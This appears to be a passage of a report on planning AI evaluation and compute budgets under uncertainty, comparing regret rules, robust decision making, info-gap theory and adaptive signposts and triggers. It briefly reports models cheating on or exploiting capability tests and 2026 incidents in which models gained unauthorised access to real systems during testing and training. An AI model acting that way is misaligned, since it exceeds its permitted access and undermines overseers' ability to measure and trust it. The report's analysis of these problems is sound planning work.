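| Measure | Buy $7.1 million | Buy $12.3 million | Buy $15.3 million | Buy $5 million plus the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
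| Highest total cost, in $ million | 39.9 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Largest regret, in $ million | 24.6 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Needs for which regret is $10 million or less | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Needs for which regret is $5 million or less | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The developer would buy $15.3 million under maximin and choose the option under minimax regret. Without the option, its choice depends on where it sets the limit. The $12.3 million purchase is acceptable for every need if the limit is $10 million, but for none if the limit is $5 million, because it is a compromise that is never very good.

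Maximin can select opposite plans depending on which outcomes the developer counts. It selected the smallest purchase when the developer looked only at profit, and it selects the largest now that shortages count against a plan, so a manager who asks for "the cautious option" could mean either.

McPhail and colleagues examined disagreements between robustness measures in *Robustness Metrics* (2018). They applied different measures to a water-supply problem in Australia, the operation of an Italian lake, and flood protection for a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine. The ranking of plans could change with the measure because the measures differed in whether they used absolute results or regret, how much risk aversion they reflected, and whether they rewarded good results or steady ones. If one plan does better than another in every future, all these measures rank it at least as high.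 Disagreements arise when each plan does better in some futures, as is usually the case when a planner needs an analysis.

The developer should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results. Otherwise, whoever wants a particular purchase can look for a measure that favours it. The choice should depend on what the company can bear. A limit on regret makes sense for a company that would fail if it lost more than a certain amount, whereas total cost may matter more to one that has to raise the cash.

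### Info-gap and its critics

*Info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the plan fails. In symbols, if *ñ* is the estimated need, *r* is the largest acceptable regret and *h* is the factor by which the estimate may be wrong, then

robustness of a plan = the largest *h* for which its regret stays at or below *r* for every need between *ñ*/*h* and *ñ* × *h*

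Measuring the error as a factor suits a quantity that grows by doubling. Suppose the developer's best estimate of its need is $7.1 million and its limit on regret is again $10 million. If it buys $7.1 million, regret stays within the limit until the need reaches $10.4 million, so the estimate can be off by a factor of 1.5. If it buys $12.3 million, the estimate can be off by a factor of 2.2. If it buys $15.3 million, the factor is only 1.3, because regret passes $10 million once the need falls below $5.3 million. Under the option plan, the factor is 2.6 if the capacity arrives on time.

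The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". His main complaint is that it explores the neighbourhood of an estimate that is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. If the developer's best estimate were $3.2 million, the purchase of $7.1 million would tolerate an error of a factor of 3.3, and the purchase of $12.3 million only 1.4. This reverses their ranking, although the plans and the developer's limit haven't changed. Info-gap gives the developer no way to choose the starting estimate.

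Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is just a form of maximin, since it finds the worst result within each neighbourhood. Ben-Haim replies that it is a satisficing method and never finds the worst outcome among all possible needs. Searching for that outcome would be useless if the need had no upper bound, because every purchase would then have an unlimited worst case. Sniedovich seems to be right about the mathematics, since he has shown formally that the calculation can be written as a maximin problem. But Ben-Haim's point is about the planner's aim, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

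The complaint about the starting estimate matters more in practice. The best reply to it is that planners usually have an estimate and should want to know how wrong it can be before the plan fails. That is reasonable for next month's token price. But for next year's evaluation bill, the developer has three growth rates and no agreed way to choose between them, so an analysis centred on one would hide the disagreement that most needs examining.

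### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, can object that all these methods still rely on probabilities but leave them unstated. Complete class theorems establish that, under fairly general conditions, any decision rule that isn't plainly inferior to another is equivalent, at least in the limit, to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. For example, minimax regret gives the same purchase, $12.3 million, as a buyer would choose who thinks every need in the range is equally likely.

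Analysts can also introduce probabilities when they choose which futures to run. The water plan's failure rate of 23 per cent isn't a probability, and the IPCC's warning about sets of scenarios applies to it. If the researchers had added a second projection much like their high-growth one, the rate would have risen to about 30 per cent, even though nothing about California had changed. Analysts therefore have to justify giving every future the same weight.

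The objection has merit, and RDM's users partly accept it. They often test plans against several sets of probabilities, but they avoid agreeing on a single set at the outset. Once scenario discovery has found the condition that matters, they can ask how likely that condition would have to be to change the decision.

For the developer, that condition is the supplier delivering late on the option. If the need is certain to be high, the option plan has a lower average regret than buying $12.3 million as long as the chance of lateness is below about 26 per cent. If the three needs are equally likely, the threshold is about 49 per cent. Staff who believe the supplier will be late one time in ten can therefore choose the option without agreeing on how fast AI will progress. If they believe it will be late four times in ten, the choice still depends on how likely a high need is.

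A good Bayesian analyst could produce the same figures by varying the probabilities, so the two approaches differ largely in the order of the work. RDM has a practical advantage here because colleagues can more easily judge whether a particular supplier will be late than agree on a probability distribution for everything that might affect the budget. A developer with good statistics on its suppliers and its needs would gain little from RDM and would do better with the newsvendor rule.

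Neither approach helps with a future that nobody has thought of. Adding the late option to the developer's list of futures raises that plan's largest regret from $2.8 million to $31.9 million. Under minimax regret, the developer would then choose the $12.3 million purchase instead. Adding another future could change the choice again.

### Whether people choose better with scenarios

RDM relies on people making better decisions when they can examine many futures. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested a related idea in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large set of strategies, but one group's version presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other's as forecasts.

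The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but participants with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainty. This seemed to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

This supports the claim that presentation affects decisions, but "more robust" doesn't necessarily mean "better". A strategy that protects against the worst future usually does less well in the others, and whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how likely the worst future is. A tool that makes people worry more about bad outcomes would improve the decisions of an overconfident group and could worsen those of a timid one. Lempert helped develop RDM, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

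Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments that had tested whether scenario planning influenced managers' judgement, and all three used students. Two examined its effect on confidence and reached conflicting conclusions. In the third, scenarios made participants less influenced by how a problem was worded, and participants rated their own decisions as better.

An experiment on production planning, which is closer to the developer's problem, had a less encouraging result. Some participants received only a product's past demand, while others also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those with scenarios made less accurate forecasts and set production further from the ideal level. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest demand figure and discount the other. A planner at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, just after revenue had more than tripled in a quarter, could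 have made the same mistake by focusing on a boom scenario and discounting a slump scenario.

An RDM analysis offers some protection against this because it calculates how a plan performs in every future, including those that planners find implausible. People can still ignore the results, so the developer should show its managers the regret table as well as the stories behind the three needs.

### The method's use in AI

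No completed RDM analysis of an AI developer's evaluation or compute budget appears to be public. Anthropic's account of its own planning comes closest, but neither its executives' interviews nor its filings describe a systematic search for conditions that would make a plan fail.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list RDM among several techniques for choosing between options such as releasing, delaying or restricting a model. They conclude that the suitability of these techniques for the most advanced AI "remains largely untested and highly context-dependent", and they say the same of cost-benefit analysis and decision trees. They are more critical of cost-benefit analysis than of RDM, because they consider it poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high.

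Their review also suggests why release decisions would be a hard place to start. RDM requires a measure of success. Aviation and nuclear power authorities define acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, but AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, not on how much harm is likely to follow. An analyst could test whether a plan keeps a model below a threshold in thousands of futures, but the test would not show whether the public would be safe in any of them.

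Budgets are an easier case because money, machine hours and weeks of delay are all measurable, and a spreadsheet can calculate them for thousands of futures in seconds. Many public agencies can't use RDM because building a suitable model costs too much, but an evaluation team could begin with a formula as simple as the invented developer's. The team would mainly struggle to value a missed danger. It could avoid putting a price on one by reporting the number of dropped tests separately from cost and letting managers decide how many they would accept to save a given sum.

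Most published proposals concern public policy. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond together after one. The policies contain triggers, such as a test result that requires stricter security, but each applies only within one company. A cyberattack that disrupted safety systems at biological laboratories, for example, would need a joint response that no company's policy describes.

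Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to close this gap. A public authority would publish a set of dangerous scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. The registry borrows RDM's idea of testing plans against many futures, but it relies on people reading the filings rather than on a computer model to calculate the results.

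Another proposal, which cites Mengesha's, is for an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy organisations to test their strategies against. The proposal's author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, but warned that if many organisations relied on the model, they would share its blind spots and might fail together.

Companies would resist the registry. Mengesha notes that vague plans leave them more freedom and bargaining power with regulators, and suggests rewarding good filings with access to public computing capacity or government contracts. Companies might also have to post bonds that they would lose if they didn't act when their own conditions were met. The list of resources would probably be the most useful part of a filing for compute planning. An authority with every developer's list could check whether several were counting on the same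 spare chips.

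## Adaptive planning: signposts, triggers and lead times

The invented developer's option plan failed only in futures where the extra capacity came too late, so the developer needs a rule for when to call the option. Adaptive planning is a family of methods for writing such rules. A planner takes a few actions now, decides how to respond if the plan's assumptions fail, and then watches for signs that they are failing. A *signpost* is a quantity the planner watches, and a *trigger* is the signpost value at which the planner makes the response chosen in advance.

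### From assumptions to pathways

RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army, which wanted to plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that the Army's earlier method extended current trends into a likely future. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and many of the Army's plans had assumed it would be the enemy.

In the newer method, planners start with an existing plan and identify the assumptions it depends on. They look for those that a plausible event could break within the planning period and whose failure would force a large change in the plan. Dewar calls these "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. One such assumption for the hypothetical developer is that its test tasks will still be hard enough for next year's models.

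For each such assumption, the planner chooses signposts and two kinds of action. A *shaping action* is meant to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if the planner would prefer that. For example, the developer could keep its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. A *hedging action* prepares for the assumption to fail. Here, the developer might draft longer tasks before anyone needs them.

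A signpost can be an event as well as a number. Dewar and colleagues retell a story about Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that depended on high gas prices. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their gas and oil markets, and political reform there could end that limit. Shell's planners listed people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from a book on strategic planning, however, and nobody has published a list of the signposts that Shell watched without result.

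Walker and colleagues developed the idea into *adaptive policymaking*, also called dynamic adaptive planning. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) summarises its steps: set the objectives, write a basic plan, strengthen it against foreseeable problems, choose signposts and triggers, and prepare a response for each trigger. The responses come in four types.

| Response | Effect on the plan | Example for the invented developer |
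|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Protects it without changing it | Borrow training chips to finish a test |
| Corrective | Adjusts it | Start building longer tasks |
| Capitalising | Takes advantage of good luck | Rent extra chips cheaply in a glut |
| Reassessment | Reopens it, because its main assumptions have failed | Stop timing people and find another way to measure difficulty |

Adaptive policymaking gives little guidance on the order in which to take actions. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore combined it with *adaptation pathways*, which are sequences of actions. Each action has a *tipping point*, the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives, and a "sell-by date", the time when that condition is met. The date varies between scenarios, so analysts calculate it for many of them and draw the possible sequences on a chart that looks like a metro map. In Haasnoot and colleagues'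 example, the current policy fails after four years. One of the four replacements lasts only about five years more, two last a century in every scenario, and the fourth lasts a century in all but one, where the planner has to change again.

The map also shows which choices rule out others. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to a large Dutch lake that supplies fresh water and has to drain into a rising sea. If the government installed bigger pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra fresh water by letting the level rise. A developer that laid off its human testers because automated tests were cheaper would face a similar problem when it next needed people to attempt long tasks.

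### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are probably the best-documented use of these methods. The Thames Barrier closes against storm tides and unusually high tides, and walls along the river hold back ordinary ones. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often. According to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Raising the walls upstream lets the barrier stay open during higher tides, so it closes less often.

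The plan sets similar limits elsewhere. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) uses the water level that has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. A new or improved barrier must be ready before that level exceeds 6.5 metres above the national reference height at the present barrier. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how to work out a decision deadline from a limit. Planners project when the indicator will reach the limit, then subtract the time needed for planning and construction.

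Every five years, the Environment Agency checks whether the estuary is changing as expected, and every ten years it updates the plan. It monitors ten indicators, from sea level to public attitudes, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). It can then change the deadlines, revise its recommendations or switch to another pathway. The table shows what the first full review changed, drawing mostly on the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

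| Item | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise the defences downstream, first stage | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose what to do about the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved partly because of new climate projections and partly because of a better model. Brand and Haigh's tool simulates many possible years instead of following an average, and it includes multi-year tidal cycles. A peak in one of those cycles can push closures past the limit before the long-run trend would.

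Downstream, the deadline stayed the same, but work must now begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, only because the Agency raised its estimate of the planning time. An AI developer that tracks its models closely but never checks how long its own purchases take could miss this kind of change.

The required heights of the defences stay the same when the deadlines change, so a revised forecast doesn't reopen the whole plan. The Environment Agency also pays to keep its choices open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that until the Agency picks one of seven options for the barrier, it needs rights to land for all of them, including some land it will never use.

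This cautious timetable suits a slow hazard. Sea level at Southend rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that pace it would rise about 11 centimetres in the 30 years between choosing an option and having it work. The reviews can also run late without much harm. In 2021 the Agency expected to publish the updated plan in 2022, and it appeared in April 2023. For an AI developer, at the middle of its three growth rates, the time horizon of its models would double during a four-month delay.

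Nobody can yet tell whether the plan has served London better than a conventional one would have. Dewar and colleagues argue that even years of monitoring a single plan can't prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel, and London can't run two plans for the Thames at once.

### When to act

The Thames planners count back from a limit along a fairly gentle curve. For a quantity that doubles every *d* days, the same reasoning gives a simple formula. If the quantity must not reach a limit *T* before the response is ready, and the response takes *D* days, the planner has to start when *D* days of growth remain. Growth over *D* days multiplies the quantity by 2^(*D*/*d*), so the trigger is

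*T* × 2^(−*D*/*d*)

Suppose the invented developer's task suite stops giving usable measurements when a model's time horizon reaches 64 hours. The developer's best model is at 16 hours today, two doublings below the limit. The table gives the time horizon at which the developer has to start building a replacement suite.

| Doubling time | Days until the suite fails | Trigger if building takes 120 days | Trigger if building takes 365 days |
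|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 392 | 42 hours | 17.6 hours |
| 122 days | 244 | 32 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 89 days | 178 | 25 hours | 3.7 hours |

With a lead time of 120 days, the developer can wait for a signal at any of the three growth rates. If the lead time is 365 days, it can wait only at the slowest rate, and for just 27 days. The triggers for the other two rates have already passed, about four months ago at the middle rate and about six months ago at the fastest.

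A year is a plausible assumption. Having three people attempt each of 60 tasks that take 64 hours each would occupy six testers for 48 weeks, even if every attempt succeeded.

The lead time must also include the wait for the next measurement. The developer tests six models a year, or one about every 61 days, and its horizon could cross the trigger the day after a test. Adding 61 days to the 120-day lead time lowers the triggers to 34, 23 and 16 hours. If a committee took a month to approve the spending, the delay would lower them further.

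The measurement could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a cautious developer would divide its triggers by 2.3. Even without allowing for the wait between tests, the 120-day triggers would fall to about 18, 14 and 11 hours, and the two lowest would be below today's reading.

### When waiting cannot work

Rearranging the formula gives the longest lead time that still allows a planner to wait. If the quantity is now at *L*, waiting works only if

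*D* < *d* × log₂(*T*/*L*)

The right-hand side is the time left before the limit, which for the developer is 392, 244 or 178 days. A planner whose lead time is longer than this will be late even with a perfectly accurate signal, so better monitoring will not help. Dewar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking whether there will be a warning and whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If the answer to either question is no, and the action would take too long once the assumption had failed, they advise considering the action now.

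The developer with a 365-day lead time should therefore start building without waiting for a trigger, unless it is confident in the slowest growth rate. But building one longer suite may not get it out of trouble. By the time the new suite is ready, the horizon will have grown by 2^(*D*/*d*), and if the developer wants to wait for a signal before starting the suite after that, the new one needs room for the same growth again. It therefore has to measure horizons of at least

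*L* × 2^(2*D*/*d*)

At the middle growth rate, a lead time of 120 days calls for tasks that take a person about 63 hours each. A lead time of 365 days calls for tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. No evaluation team could pay people to attempt 60 such tasks, so a developer with a one-year lead time has to build several suites at once or use a measure that doesn't depend on timing people.

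Cutting the lead time is usually a better investment. If the developer could build a suite in 240 days instead of 365, its trigger at the middle rate would rise from 8 hours to 16.4, just above today's horizon. It could shorten the build by drafting tasks before it has approval to finish them and by paying testers a retainer. Like the Agency's rights to land, these preparations cost little and may turn out to be unnecessary.

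The same test applies to chips, though their triggers depend on total capacity needs as well as task length. A twelve-month delivery time spans three doublings at the middle growth rate. A developer that waits until half its evaluation chip capacity is in use before ordering more has only one doubling, or four months, before it runs out.

### False alarms and missed signals

So far the signpost has been a clean number. Real ones are noisy, and a planner has to decide how sure to be before acting. The reasoning behind the newsvendor rule works here too. If acting unnecessarily costs *w* and failing to act when necessary costs *m*, the planner should act once the probability *p* that action is necessary satisfies

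*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

Suppose building longer tasks too early wastes $0.5 million, because some will leak or test the wrong thing, while lacking them delays a release by four weeks at a cost of $2 million a week. The developer should then start building whenever the chance of needing the tasks exceeds about 6 per cent, because it would break even if 16 out of 17 alarms were false.

If the response were instead to halt a release for ten weeks, a false alarm would cost $20 million, and the developer would reasonably want much stronger evidence before acting. It makes sense to set lower triggers for cheap actions than for expensive ones, so that the developer starts drafting tasks after an early, doubtful signal but stops work only after a later, clearer one.

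Planners often try to avoid false alarms by waiting for a second reading. Suppose each test has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly showing that the horizon has passed the trigger, and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly showing that it hasn't. Requiring two positive tests in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to 4 per cent, but raises the chance of missing a real crossing to 36 per cent. It also adds 61 days, half a doubling at the middle rate. The 4 and 36 per cent figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same badly timed tasks, the second will mostly repeat the first's error.

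Some signals stay ambiguous for years. The Environment Agency found that flows in the Thames and its tributaries were increasing, but couldn't tell a lasting change from natural variation. Dewar and colleagues had the same difficulty with political signposts. Army planners wanted to know when the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and they concluded that no single peacekeeping mission would settle it, so planners would have to weigh a collection of events for and against. They found technological signposts easier, because a new weapon has to go through demonstrations before an army can use it.

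AI capabilities should be more like weapons in giving advance warning, but some have arrived with almost none, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons that surprised everyone in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and they advise hedging immediately where such a surprise is possible. The timing rule assumes steady doubling, so it doesn't protect against a jump, but a reserve of unassigned staff and chips gives some protection.

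Signposts can also be manipulated deliberately. Dewar and colleagues had manipulation by enemies in mind, but a developer measuring its own models also has reasons to prefer a low reading when a high one would oblige it to spend money or delay a product. It can lower the reading in many ways, including through how it counts attempts in which the model cheated. With a trigger at 32 hours and a limit of 64, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours, would require no action from the developer, while the other two estimates would mean that its suite has already failed. The choice of token budget affects the reading almost as much.

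Fixing the method in writing before the test removes most of this freedom, as does giving the measurement to somebody who won't have to pay for the response. Neither helps if the model is exploiting the test. The developer would then need a second signpost that doesn't rely on test scores, such as the length of the tasks its staff hand to the model.

### What sets off an evaluation

AI companies have used triggers of this sort to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and also every three months. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a fourfold rule fires

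ln *G* / ln 4

times a year. The growth rates in this table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Tests a year | Days between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 2.0 | 187 |
| 30-fold | 2.5 | 149 |
| 250-fold | 4.0 | 92 |

The rule is fairly insensitive to growth, since doubling *G* adds only one test every two years. This is reassuring because a company can count its chips to find its raw compute, but nobody can measure improvements in algorithms precisely.

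Capability growth between tests is more worrying. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the time horizon doubles every 122 days, the horizon grows 2.3-fold from one test to the next. A model that tested just below a dangerous level could be well past it before the next test is due. Thresholds in such a policy therefore need a safety margin of at least 2.3-fold, and more if the measurement is uncertain.

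A compute rule also misses progress that doesn't come from training compute. When AISI gave the same models more tokens, it measured a horizon seven times as long, but a rule based on effective compute would not have fired. The three-month rule partly compensates, since it fires whatever the source of progress. However, a calendar rule can be late to catch a jump in training compute, because a company may run its largest training job the week after a scheduled test.

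The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) uses a broader list of trigger points. It requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points that a company may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standards, but if they turn up something troubling, the company must test more broadly or more deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment. Whatever the lighter tests find, every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market.

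Running light tests often, and thorough tests only when the light results warrant them, is a sensible way to spend an evaluation budget. However, the Code lets each company set the values that trigger testing. A signatory could test after every twofold increase in compute or every twentyfold one, as long as it describes and justifies the choice in the framework it gives to the AI Office. The light tests may also use less thorough elicitation, so they are likely to miss abilities that appear only with large token budgets.

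The Code applies a similar rule to the framework itself. The company must reassess it every year, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework no longer works, for instance because of a serious incident or a new way of developing models. In the reassessment, the company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. If the time horizon of models doubles every 122 days, that means judging safeguards against models with eight times the present horizon.

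Many safety policies also require action before a model reaches a threshold, so developers must allow for lead time. In METR's example framework, one tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. A developer must have strong protection against model theft in place before it *develops* a model that reaches this tier. If that protection took a year to build, the developer would have to start when its models' horizon on such projects was 2.2 hours, 1 hour or 28 minutes, depending on the growth rate. A company that waited until eight hours to start would be out of compliance for the whole year. Google's alert thresholds are an attempt to address this problem.

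### Whether a promised action survives competition

Triggers only matter if the company does what it said it would. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The simplest explanation is the one in the title of Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

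An example with invented figures shows why such a pledge is hard to keep. Suppose a ten-week pause would save a developer $30 million in expected losses from accidents and lawsuits. The delay costs $20 million in profit if no rival has a comparable model, but $40 million if one does, because customers leave and don't return. Pausing therefore leaves the developer $10 million better off if it is ahead and $10 million worse off if it isn't. It could make the promise sincerely while it had a lead, then find a year later that keeping it would cost more than breaking it.

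A company is more honest about this if its policy includes an exception for close competition, and pausing alone may achieve little if its rivals release equally dangerous models anyway. But the exception applies when companies are racing, which is probably when they are most tempted to cut testing short. If three evenly matched companies all have the same exception, none of them pauses. If all three paused together, customers would have no rival to switch to, the cost to each company would fall back to $20 million, and each would be better off than if none had paused. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

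This is an argument for triggers that bind everyone at once. The Code's requirement for a full assessment before release works roughly this way among its signatories, although any clause that excuses a company because a competitor has released something unsafe would bring the problem back. The bonds that Mengesha suggests are another possibility. In the example, the developer would gain $10 million by breaking its promise once a rival has caught up, so the bond would have to be larger than that to change its decision. It would also need to grow with the company's revenue, or it would be too small to matter within a year or two.

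Budget triggers are easier to keep than promises to pause, because starting a new task suite costs the hypothetical developer a few million dollars at most and doesn't lose it customers to competitors. The work is still easy to postpone in a busy quarter, because the harm from postponing appears months later. The developer can make postponing harder by signing a contract now with an outside organisation that begins work when the measured horizon reaches the trigger, and by paying part of the fee in advance. A manager who wanted to skip the work would then have to cancel the contract and explain why.

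## Whether the methods work when the scenarios keep changing

All these methods start from a list of growth rates, plans or signposts. In AI, the list can go out of date before the chips arrive, and how much that matters depends on what has changed.

The future may *move within the range* of the scenarios, for example if the invented developer's models improve at the slowest of its three growth rates. It may *break out of the range* if a quantity the planner was tracking reaches a value that no scenario included. Or it may bring a *new variable*, meaning a cost, constraint or aim that nobody had listed.

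The methods work well when scenarios change within the range. In those cases, the regret rule limits the developer's loss, and triggers give the developer time to act as long as lead times are short. Breaks and new variables are harder to handle.

### A fourfold jump in July

Suppose the hypothetical developer's models improve at the middle rate until July, when a new training technique suddenly makes their time horizon four times as long. Growth then continues as before. By the end of the year, the horizon is

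4 × 16 × 2^(365/122) ≈ 509 hours

and the yearly bill is $28.4 million instead of $7.1 million. Even the developer's wider range stopped at $22 million. A jump of this size is plausible. AISI's measured horizon rose sevenfold when it gave the same models more tokens.

| Plan | Missing capacity, in $ million | Weeks of delay | Regret, in $ million | Tasks it can afford, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
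| Buy $7.1 million | 21.3 | 43 | 64 | 15 |
| Buy $12.3 million | 16.1 | 32 | 48 | 25 |
| Buy $15.3 million | 13.1 | 26 | 39 | 32 |
| Buy $5 million plus the option | 13.1 | 26 | 40 | 32 |
| The same, if the developer calls the option too late | 23.4 | 47 | 71 | 10 |

The regret rule was supposed to limit the developer's regret to $9.1 million, but the actual figure is five times that. The ranking of the plans changes less, because no plan has any capacity above $15.3 million, so the jump adds the same $39 million to each plan's regret in the old high case. If the developer had included the jump among its futures, minimax regret would have favoured the $15.3 million purchase over the option plan, but only by the $1 million option fee.

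Widening the range to include such jumps is not a good solution. With an upper end of $28.4 million, the developer would buy $22.1 million of capacity under the regret rule. If growth then proved slow, $18.9 million of that capacity would be excess, almost four times the developer's reserves.

A larger option would be much safer. Buying $5 million of capacity and an option on another $23.4 million would cost $2.3 million in fees and limit regret to $4.1 million in every case, including the jump. However, the supplier might not be able to deliver if other developers exercised their options at the same time.

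The trigger for building longer tasks would work, but the response would be too small. At the middle growth rate and with a lead time of 120 days, the developer would start building in early May and finish at the end of August. It would have designed the suite for horizons of up to about 125 hours, but its models would have reached about 250 hours by then.

### What still helps after a jump

The developer can limit the damage if it has ranked its tests by importance. Suppose 20 of its 60 tasks test for the most dangerous abilities. If its budget covers only 32 tasks, it can still run all 20, plus 12 others. If it dropped tasks at random, it would lose about nine of the 20. The developer can draw up the ranking in January because it doesn't depend on a forecast. In July, it should check whether the new technique has made a different ability dangerous.

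Capacity that can be reassigned also helps. Inference makes up just over half of the developer's bill, so borrowing chips from training could cover about $6.8 million of the $13.1 million shortage under the two larger plans. That would cut the delay from 26 weeks to 13. The rest of the shortage is testers' time.

Companies can move people too. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The invented developer's missing baselines would take about 42,000 hours, which 150 engineers could work in seven weeks, at least on software tasks.

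Delaying the release is the last resort. A finished model's abilities stay roughly the same during a delay, so the developer has time to complete its tests, whereas a forecast of next year's models has to account for abilities that are still changing. The developer also doesn't have to delay the whole release. Any developer that had bought $12.3 million of capacity could immediately run the 20 most important tasks, which would cost $9.5 million, and then release the model to a few customers while it ran the rest. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it tested safeguards, and then planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

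### The pauses of 2026

The jump at least affected a quantity the developer was tracking. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work because some of their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests and training. Forecasts of capability growth don't cover incidents like these.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks", as Reuters quotes it, and briefly halted its own cyber evaluations. It also paused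 its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

A developer could therefore have forecast its models' time horizon perfectly and still set the wrong budget. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors. For the invented developer, this would cost about $0.7 million a year at the middle growth rate. If a four-week halt to outside tests held up a release, it would cost the developer $8 million, more than its entire $7.1 million bill.

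New safety checks also take time. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators, before each cyber evaluation, to confirm that the test environment is sealed and to have the model itself probe it for weaknesses. If these checks took five business days for each of the hypothetical developer's six models, outside evaluation would take 150 business days a year instead of 120.

Spare chips would have done little to shorten the pauses. Both companies needed more secure environments and people who could check them, and a paused training run leaves the company paying for idle chips. In the spring, Anthropic was already producing training environments faster than it could vet them.

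The aims of testing also changed. Evaluators had mostly tried to find out what a model could do, but they now also have to keep the test itself from harming outsiders, and OpenAI requires stronger evidence of a model's behaviour throughout training. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A budget that covered only longer versions of last year's tasks would have had no money for such a test.

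Whether a variable counts as new depends on how hard the planner looked for it. Nobody could have predicted when these incidents would happen, but a planner who asked what might force evaluations to stop could have listed a security failure. The table shows how each method handles the three kinds of change.

| Method | Movement within the range | Break out of the range | New variable or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
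| Ranges | Contain the outcome about as often as stated, if well calibrated | Miss; the planner can only widen the next one | Have nothing to estimate |
| Regret rule | Limits the loss | The limit no longer holds | Counts the wrong costs |
| Robust decision making | Finds plans that do well throughout | The ranking may survive, but not the figures | Needs a new uncertainty or measure of success |
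| Signposts and triggers | Prompt the right action, if lead times are short | May prompt an action that is too small | Do nothing, unless a general review catches the change |
| Ranked tests, movable capacity, delay | Useful | Useful | Useful if the new problem doesn't stop testing itself |

### How far conclusions depend on the scenarios chosen

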